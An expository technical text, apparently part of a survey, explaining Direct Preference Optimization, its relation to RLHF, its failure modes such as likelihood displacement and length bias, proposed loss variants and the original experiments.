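For each preference pair, DPO uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of both replies under the policy and under the reference model. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which SFT also computes. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities for each pair in advance.

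Ideally, the preference data comes from the reference model, with people choosing the better of two replies sampled for each prompt. Public datasets usually contain replies from another model. When Rafailov and colleagues could not get that model, they first fine-tuned their own on the preferred replies and used it as the reference. This makes the reference model's output more similar to the replies in the dataset.

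### The gradient and a worked pair

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket pushes the policy towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(…) in front of it sets the strength of the push and equals the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, currently gives to the rejected reply being the better one.

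In an example pair with β = 0.1, the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected reply has a log-ratio of −3. The policy therefore makes the chosen reply 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected reply about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The modelled chance that a person prefers the chosen reply is σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47 and the gradient weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

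Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the gap between the log-ratios in every pair is initially zero. The table shows how this gap changes for one pair during training, and includes another pair that the policy has got badly wrong.

| Gap between log-ratios | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
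| 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A gap of 20 multiplies the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one by almost 500 million. If each reply is 100 tokens long, this can come from making each token of the chosen reply only about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected reply about 10% less probable.

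A cruder method raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Its gradient has the same bracketed term as DPO's but not the weight, so a pair with a gap of 50 counts as much as a new one. A few pairs that are easy to drive apart can dominate training long after the model has learned what it can from them. Rafailov and colleagues used this unweighted loss as their "unlikelihood" baseline, and they credit the weight with preventing the breakdown they saw there.

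When annotators disagree, the weight also lets training settle at a finite margin. If 62% of annotators prefer one reply and 38% prefer the other, then at a margin of 0.5 the majority's labels widen the margin with weight 0.38 and the minority's narrow it with weight 0.62. Multiplying each weight by its share of the labels gives the same product, so the two effects cancel. Most datasets have only one label per pair, however, so the loss on any single pair keeps falling, ever more slowly, however wide the margin gets. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL limit only at the optimum, not during training, which they think is why it overfits more easily than PPO. Because the weight depends only on the margin, the loss can also fall while both replies become less probable.

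### What exactly is equivalent

The case for replacing RLHF with DPO rests on two results in the original paper. First, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences predicted by the Bradley-Terry model nor the best policy. Second, if the reference model gives every reply some probability, exactly one reward among those that differ only by such constants has the form β log(π/π_ref). A reward written this way can therefore express any pattern of preferences that an ordinary reward model can.

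DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the comparisons are unlimited and cover all replies, and if the policy can represent any distribution. RLHF must also fit its reward model perfectly and then find the true maximum of its objective. If people's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the shared optimum is the best policy for what people actually value. The two methods may still perform differently when comparisons are limited, and their policies may change in different ways during training even if they reach the same optimum.

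### Choices that no score can explain

If the Bradley-Terry model does not accurately describe people's preferences, DPO and an idealised RLHF still reach the same result, because both fit that model to the same comparisons. That result does not quite match the preferences people expressed.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much this costs. Let f(y₁, y₂) be the log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. Bradley-Terry requires f to be a difference of two scores, and differences of scores cancel around any triangle:

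$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 1, so the formula predicts log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though the majority preferences still rank the replies consistently. The fit is worse if the preferences form a cycle, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 73%. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, which predicts a tie for every pair and leaves the loss at 0.69, while a model not bound by the formula could reach 0.58.

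Wills and colleagues define I as the square of the left side of the triangle equation, averaged over random sets of three replies. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by at most I/24 plus an error caused by the network's limits. A larger network reduces this error but does not change I. When all the predicted and actual preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²I/6, so some of it is unavoidable. They leave estimating I from real data to future work, so it is hard to say yet whether the unavoidable excess is large enough to matter.

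### Bad and good starting points

The shared optimum can be poor for another reason. Let δ now stand for the log-probability of the winning reply minus that of the losing one. The formula for the best policy gives

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If β = 0.1 and the preferred reply's reward is one point higher than the rejected reply's, training should increase the difference between their log-probabilities (preferred minus rejected) by 10. If that difference is −12 in the reference model, it is −2 in the best policy, which still makes the rejected reply about seven times as probable as the preferred one. Starting differences of this size are common because a longer reply has more tokens and usually a lower total probability.

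Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw attention to this region in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Here the DPO loss falls while the policy still favours the rejected reply. In the example, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40 when δ reaches −5, but the rejected reply is still 148 times as probable as the preferred one. A falling loss shows only that the policy has moved towards the preferred reply relative to the reference model.

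Yang and colleagues go further and say that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the reference model avoids this region. That seems wrong, because when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at −2, the same solution RLHF gives. Their proof finds a policy with a lower loss by raising the probability of the preferred reply further, which works only if annotators pick the same reply every time. With such labels, the same change also lowers the loss under a good reference model. The problem they describe is real, but it comes from the KL penalty, so RLHF has it too.

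In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) look at the opposite case, where the reference model is already right. Suppose people prefer one of two replies 73% of the time and the reference model gives it 73% of the time. DPO with β = 1 raises this to 88%, and with β = 0.1 the policy almost never gives the other reply. The RLHF objective again has the same optimum. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any loss in DPO's broad family that improves the policy where the reference model is poor must make it worse where the reference model was ideal. This is a fault if the developer wants replies to reflect the spread of people's tastes, but much less of one if there is a best answer.

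### Replies that nobody compared

Gaps in the data do separate the two methods. Suppose a prompt has three replies and the dataset compares only A with B. DPO's loss then depends on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B and on nothing else, so these two policies have exactly the same loss:

| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
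| Policy 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2.10 |

In 97% of cases, Policy 2 gives a reply that nobody has judged. RLHF would penalize this because it computes its KL penalty on replies sampled from the policy. DPO computes log-ratios only for replies in the dataset, so its loss doesn't directly account for the unjudged replies.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that unless the data cover the whole range of replies, a policy can fit the comparisons it was given and still score minus infinity on RLHF's objective, by producing replies that the reference model never would. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO needs data that cover whatever any candidate policy might produce, while online reinforcement learning only needs data that cover the best policy's replies.

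These are worst cases. If a policy starts as a copy of the reference model and takes small steps, nothing in particular pushes it toward C, but updates made for other prompts could move it there, and nothing in the loss would prevent that. RLHF's protection is also limited. At β = 0.1, the penalty on policy 2 is only 0.21 points of reward, so a reward model that overrates C by more than that could lead PPO to the same result.

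### Policies that cannot reach the optimum

The derivation treats the policy as a table with a free entry for every reply. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are replies, so changing the probability of one reply changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this mismatch can lead to very poor results, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

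Their example has three replies, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each reply has a probability of one third. Changing θ can make either A or B more likely, but it always makes the other less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and the few that involve B have almost no effect. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO matches that figure by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best reply. The table shows the result for β = 2.

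| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| After RLHF with accurate rewards | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

In this example, DPO leaves the model worse than it was. RLHF learns the three rewards separately from the policy, then looks for the θ that gives the highest reward, so it moves θ in the opposite direction from DPO. DPO would also have moved the right way if most of the comparisons had been between A and B. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards its policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The mix of pairs matters much less in RLHF once the reward model is accurate.

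A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, and the example proves only that the reversal can happen. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more balanced account in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They judge each method by the true reward it achieves minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
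| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

A weak reward model loses information that DPO, which skips that step, keeps. In small experiments on safety data, Shi and colleagues weakened each part of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in turn. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, RLHF did better. When they left the policy whole and trained only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. (This was a version of DPO that gets new comparisons during training.)

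They also argue that DPO needs more data than a separate reward model does. A reward model only has to score the finished reply, whereas a policy has to choose each token in light of all the ways the reply might continue, which depend on the reference model as well as the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token example with d features, of which only k affect the reward, the reward model's squared error after n comparisons is on the order of (k log d)/n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are roughly 70 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The proof covers only this artificial task, but in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, an ordinary reward model also learned better than DPO's implicit one when data were scarce.

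### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 large received the first few words of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. Only this task had a known true reward, which was the score from a sentiment classifier. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave 150,000 preference pairs.

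They then trained models in 22 runs with different methods and penalty strengths, and plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 large and trained for only three passes over the data. That may explain part of the lead, but it cannot explain why DPO also beat PPO with the true scores, which used no learned reward model. In that comparison, PPO maximised the objective less well. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises efficiently when labels are plentiful and free of noise.

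The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences that earlier researchers had collected on another model's summaries. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is). DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell towards that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less.

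The four-point lead is small compared with the effect of the judge's instructions. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when it did not, which would put PPO ahead. The researchers used the prompt whose results better matched people's judgments. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. On summaries, then, DPO did at least as well as this PPO model, and probably somewhat better, with hardly any tuning of β.

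The third task, the closest to what a chatbot does, used Anthropic's 170,000 helpful-and-harmless dialogues, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies, applied DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the model's replies to single-turn prompts with the dataset's preferred replies. GPT-4 favored the DPO model's replies more often than not, and only best-of-128 came close to the same result.

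Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO dialogue model to compare with DPO. They tried a 6-billion-parameter Pythia that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter model. They therefore treated best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", because both methods optimize the same reward and had performed similarly on summarization.

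Best-of-n sampling is a weak stand-in for PPO. Best-of-64 did clearly better than PPO in WebGPT, but PPO did better than best-of-1,024 in AlpacaFarm with human feedback. Best-of-n could therefore overestimate or underestimate PPO's performance by more than the differences being compared. Its quality also depends on the reward model that picks the reply, and its win rate stopped improving after roughly 64 to 128 samples.

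The way replies were judged further limits what the result shows. GPT-4 was prompted to judge only which reply was more helpful, although the dataset also concerns avoiding harm, so a model could score better by complying with a harmful request. GPT-4's judgments were checked against those of humans for summaries but not for dialogue. The dataset's preferred replies, which DPO's replies were compared with, were also sometimes poor. When a user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the preferred reply doubted that it could write one and asked what the topic was. GPT-4 chose DPO's reply because it gave more detail, although its several sentences of history falsely claimed that African Americans were then the dominant ethnic group in the United States.

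The dialogue experiment shows that DPO can use a public set of comparisons to turn a small pretrained model into a chatbot whose replies GPT-4 rates as more helpful than those in the training data. It provides little evidence about whether RLHF would have done better with the same model and data.

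## How preference losses fail, and the proposed fixes

For each pair, DPO's loss depends on a single number, the gap between the log-ratios of the two replies:

$$\Delta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

DPO training can widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies without making the preferred reply more likely, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Other weaknesses are that DPO computes the gap from total log-probabilities, which depend on reply length, and that it requires a reference model and paired replies. Researchers have proposed variants of the loss for each of these problems.

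### Preferred replies that become less likely

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has brought the preferred reply's log-ratio to −1 and the rejected reply's to −5. The gap is 4, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. But the preferred reply now has only 37% of its former probability, and the rejected reply has less than 1% of its own. The probability taken from both has gone to other replies, which do not appear in the loss.

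Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They produced it in about the simplest setting possible, where a model says in one token whether it agrees with a statement. They trained the model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during DPO, averaged over ten choices of prompt.

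| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability went to another spelling of the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, much of it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

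A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the context. DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors, which can make a third token more probable than the preferred one. As a toy case, suppose each vector is a single number that measures agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, so preferring No to Never moves the hidden vector towards agreement. If the probabilities start at 85% for No, 10% for Never and 5% for Yes, two steps of size 1 change them to 24%, 0.4% and 76%. No goes from 8.5 to 63 times as probable as Never, but Yes becomes the most probable token.

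For longer replies, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors over all the tokens of each reply, giving H_w for the preferred reply and H_l for the rejected one. They then score each pair by

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the preferred replies always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect.

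Displacement matters most in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as preferred, and used a reward model to choose when both replies were refusals, which happened for over 70% of the prompts. Training on these preferences with DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

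A fall in the preferred replies' probability is not always a bad sign, because it matters which replies gain probability instead. When the reference model has had SFT on the preferred replies, its own output resembles them, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates on summaries first rose as this average fell, and dropped only later.

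Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied where probability goes when training penalises a reply, and named the pattern they found the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it as DPO lowering the probability of every reply except the one that was already most likely. The gradient of log p explains why. Suppose four replies have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one training step lowers the log-probability of the last. The new values are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The last reply had at most 1% to lose, so most of the top reply's gain came from the two middle replies, which the step did not penalise.

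DPO also pushes up the preferred reply's probability, which would outweigh the squeeze if each reply were a single choice with its own logit. But once the texts of two real replies diverge, the upward and downward pushes act on different contexts, and the squeeze in one context can spread to the other through shared parameters.

One repair adds a penalty when the preferred reply falls below its starting probability. Pal and colleagues (2024) did this in DPOP, short for DPO-Positive:

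$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta - \lambda \max(0,\, -h_\theta(x,y_w))\,]\big)$$

In the opening example, the penalty is λ × 1 and the gap is 4, so any λ above 4 makes the total loss higher than it was before training. Other losses add an ordinary SFT term on the preferred reply. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose more when Razin and colleagues instead kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies tended to score highest, so a developer could probably get some of the benefit by dropping them.

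*MaPPO* instead weakens the penalty on the rejected reply. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes changing the optimiser to favour parameters around which the loss is flat.

### Overfitting to near-certain preferences

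If annotators always prefer one reply to another, the Bradley-Terry formula matches their preference only if the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy then never gives the losing reply, whatever the value of β. Unanimous labels are common because most pairs have only one label. Even with three labels, a reply that 80% of people prefer wins all three about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe DPO and RLHF as cases of a wider objective, which maximises some function Ψ of the probability that people prefer the policy's reply, minus the KL penalty. For DPO and RLHF, Ψ is the log-odds. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% then earns 2.31, while raising one from 50% to 60% earns 0.41. If Ψ is the probability itself, the same changes earn 0.009 and 0.1. That choice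 leads to identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target for the gap is 5, and training reduces the gap if it grows beyond that. When annotators disagree, the gap ends up smaller. If 80% prefer one reply and 20% the other, the labels set targets of +5 and −5, and the gap settles at their weighted average, 3.

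When the reference model assigns equal probability to two replies but people always prefer the first, DPO gives the first reply 100% of the time at any β. IPO gives it 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so the KL setting still has an effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference with three-reply examples but trained no language models. They suggest that RLHF suffers less than DPO because its reward model never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data perfectly, and this underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

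When each pair has only one label, IPO sets the same target for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one. It also belongs to the family of losses that Hu and colleagues analysed, because its target is a gap of 5 even where the reference model's replies were already ideal.

### Longer replies

A reply's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so making every token 1% more probable adds about 1 to the log-ratio of a 100-token reply and about 3 to that of a 300-token reply. If annotators tend to prefer longer replies, training can widen the gap between many preferred and rejected replies at once by favouring length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that replies kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after their true win rate stopped improving. In their own tests, length explained more of the implicit reward in a 1-billion-parameter model than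 in larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but the model still got worse with too much training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes a reply's likelihood so that length counts for less. It reports better performance with replies 10% to 40% shorter.

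*SimPO* (2024) replaces the sum with an average. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q_w - q_l\,] - \gamma\big)$$

where q is a reply's log-probability divided by |y|, its number of tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred reply should win. A 1% rise per token now counts the same at any length. Suppose a preferred reply has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1. By total log-probability the rejected reply is far ahead, at −100 against −240, but by SimPO's measure the preferred one leads.

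According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), DPO's loss commonly falls while the policy still favours the rejected reply. SimPO, which also drops the reference model, avoids this by scoring replies with the likelihoods the policy uses to generate text.

### Training without pairs

Users of a chatbot mostly see one reply at a time, so their reactions don't form pairs. *KTO* (2024) learns from single replies marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Here the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between policy and reference model:

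$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\pm\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y) - z_0\,]\big)\Big]$$

The sign is plus for a good reply and minus for a bad one, and developers can use the weights λ_y to balance unequal numbers of each. Good replies therefore have to gain more than the average reply the policy now gives.

KTO's gradient is largest near the reference point and fades in both directions. This probably explains why KTO resists wrong labels, a property that *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) mentions. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, some of which are mislabelled. At a margin of −2, DPO's weight is 0.88, while KTO's is 0.10, down from 0.25 at zero. But KTO also learns slowly from hard examples with correct labels. In its developers' tests, KTO matched or beat methods that use pairs, though the developers add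 that no one loss is best in every setting.

Another approach keeps the pairs but asks for more information. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that a pair may contain two good replies, which a model should imitate, or two bad ones, which it should avoid. Their method, RDPO, uses the difference G between the two replies' ratings:

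$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G\Big)$$

A pair with a large difference in ratings has to reach a wider gap. But G is the same for ratings of 9 and 8 as for 2 and 1, so RDPO still does not distinguish a pair of good replies from a pair of bad ones. Averaged over three starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO and SimPO. Those three losses did not use the ratings, so the result is evidence for the value of the extra information at least as much as for the value of the loss.

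### Training without a reference model

The idea of a direct loss without reference probabilities is as old as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published theirs in the same month. It has one term for the preference and an SFT term on a target reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

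Once the preferred reply leads by δ, the first term is zero and no longer affects training. SLiC-HF therefore already had a finite margin, as IPO does, and an SFT term like those that later researchers added to counter displacement. On Reddit summaries, it clearly improved on SFT and was competitive with an earlier PPO system, even when it was trained on human feedback on another model's summaries.

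*ORPO* (2024) merges SFT and preference training into one stage, so no fine-tuned reference model exists yet. Write p for the average probability per token, exp(log π_θ(y|x)/|y|). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

The second term compares odds instead of probabilities because a model without SFT can easily push the probability of the rejected reply too low. If p_w is 0.5, p_l must fall to 0.025 for a probability ratio of 20, but only to about 0.048 for an odds ratio of 20. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, so ORPO depends on those replies being good, not just better than the rejected ones.

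Losses that drop the reference model save less memory than it seems. *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can use as little memory if developers compute the reference probabilities separately. Without a reference model, only the loss settings and the length of training limit how far the policy drifts.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policy can still get worse as training continues. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and a log-ratio version of SLiC on Reddit summarization, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

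For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With d the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. With weak KL limits, models often peaked after a quarter of a single pass over the data. The smallest model went wrong almost at once. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline, which supports the theory behind IPO's fixed target.

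Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to judge actual replies to know when to stop training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss giving no information about replies that nobody compared. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Because the policy is also the implicit reward model, an error in the reward for an unfamiliar reply directly changes how often the policy gives that reply.

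### Pairwise CRINGE and a second round

A natural response is to collect judgements on the replies that the policy has started to give. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, did this with DPO and with a pairwise version of CRINGE, the loss that contrasts each bad token with a likely alternative. Their loss treats the preferred reply as good and the rejected one as bad, then multiplies the result by a gate:

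$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\Big(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\Big)\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}}(y_l)\Big], \qquad M = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

M is positive when the model already favours the preferred reply. With the first-round settings, b = −10 and τ = 10, the gate is 0.88 at M = −30, 0.27 at zero and 0.02 at M = 30, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. The loss has no KL penalty. It acts on single tokens and, because raising M lowers the gate, also on whole replies, as DPO does. Replacing the gate with a hard switch removes the effect on whole replies, and it did worse.

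It is unclear whether the experiments averaged log-probabilities over tokens, as the code printed in the paper does. These averages typically differ by much less than 10. If the experiments used them, the gate was about 0.27 for nearly every pair, and most of the method's benefit must have come from the push on whole replies.

The training has four steps:

1. Train on the original human preference pairs.
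2. Have the model write four replies to each of 20,000 new instructions.
3. Score them with a reward model and pair the best reply with the worst.
4. Start again from the SFT model and train on the old and new pairs together.

In a first test of repetition, GPT-2 repeated 15 three-word sequences per reply after SFT, while people repeated about 0.9. Pairwise CRINGE and DPO both came close to the human figure. Binary CRINGE, which does not use the pairing, did slightly worse, and its replies had a lower F1.

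The main test used AlpacaFarm's human preferences and its simulated judges, and compared each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003. The new results are averages of three runs. SFT won 36.7% of comparisons, and AlpacaFarm's PPO model won 48.5%.

| Loss | One round | Two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| CRINGE with a hard switch | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
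| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Most of the improvement over SFT came in the first round. Pairwise CRINGE finished 4.5 points ahead of standard DPO, but only 1.8 points of that lead came from the loss, and the second round added the other 2.7. DPO gained more from a second round, 3.4 points, and finished 1.1 behind Pairwise CRINGE. That difference is small compared with AlpacaFarm's standard errors of up to 1.8 points for a single run. The second round also reintroduces a reward model, so iterative DPO loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

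### Variants under equal tuning

*SimPO* reports consistent gains over earlier losses, while Viano and colleagues rank SimPO below their own method. These comparisons are hard to interpret because each comes from people proposing a new loss, and a poorly chosen β can lower performance by more than the difference between two losses. A 2026 test of 20 DPO variants, discussed with the effects of scale, is also relevant to how these losses compare.

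In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) used grid search to tune DPO, SimPO and a new loss called MMPO on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They then trained for five passes over the data at each of three values of β. They report that MMPO was less sensitive to β, preserved general language ability better, and had competitive or higher win rates.

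Their printed code suggests a simpler reading. Let s_w and s_l be the log-probabilities of the two replies under the policy, each plus a constant that depends on β and the reference model. The code adds two terms, and they collapse into one:

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = -s_w$$

This is SFT on the preferred replies. The rejected replies have no effect, and β affects only a constant, which would explain why changing it made so little difference.

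If the experiments used this code, plain imitation of well-chosen replies was competitive with two popular preference losses, DPO and SimPO. The preferred replies were good ones to imitate, since GPT-4 had picked many of them from several candidates. But the test probably put DPO and SimPO at a disadvantage. Najafi and Fyshe selected settings by how often a model ranked the preferred reply higher, which was only weakly related to win rates in the summarisation experiments. This measure was always highest at the smallest β, which gives DPO the weakest KL limit, and in the summarisation experiments DPO models with weak KL limits peaked long before five passes.

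## Stored and fresh replies compared

Standard DPO drops the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It also trains on stored replies, while PPO trains on replies that the current model has just written. If DPO does worse than RLHF, either change could be responsible.

Suppose a stored pair compares a polite email asking for a refund with a rude one. Training soon makes the rude email very unlikely, and DPO's weight on the pair falls towards zero. Meanwhile, 40% of the model's emails now promise a phone call that the user never mentioned. Neither stored email contains such a promise, so training on the pair has almost no effect on how often the model makes one. If developers sample two new emails from the current model, there is a 48% chance that exactly one will contain the promise, and a scorer can mark that one as worse.

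This works only if the scorer gives the mistake a low score. In RLHF the scorer is usually trained on stored pairs too, so it is not obvious that fresh replies should help.

### An early attempt with stored chats

Jaques, Shen and colleagues encountered the problem before DPO existed, in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). They put over 40 small dialogue models on a website and saved 45,179 user messages, each paired with a model's reply. They based rewards mostly on signs of satisfaction in what users wrote next, such as laughter or positive sentiment.

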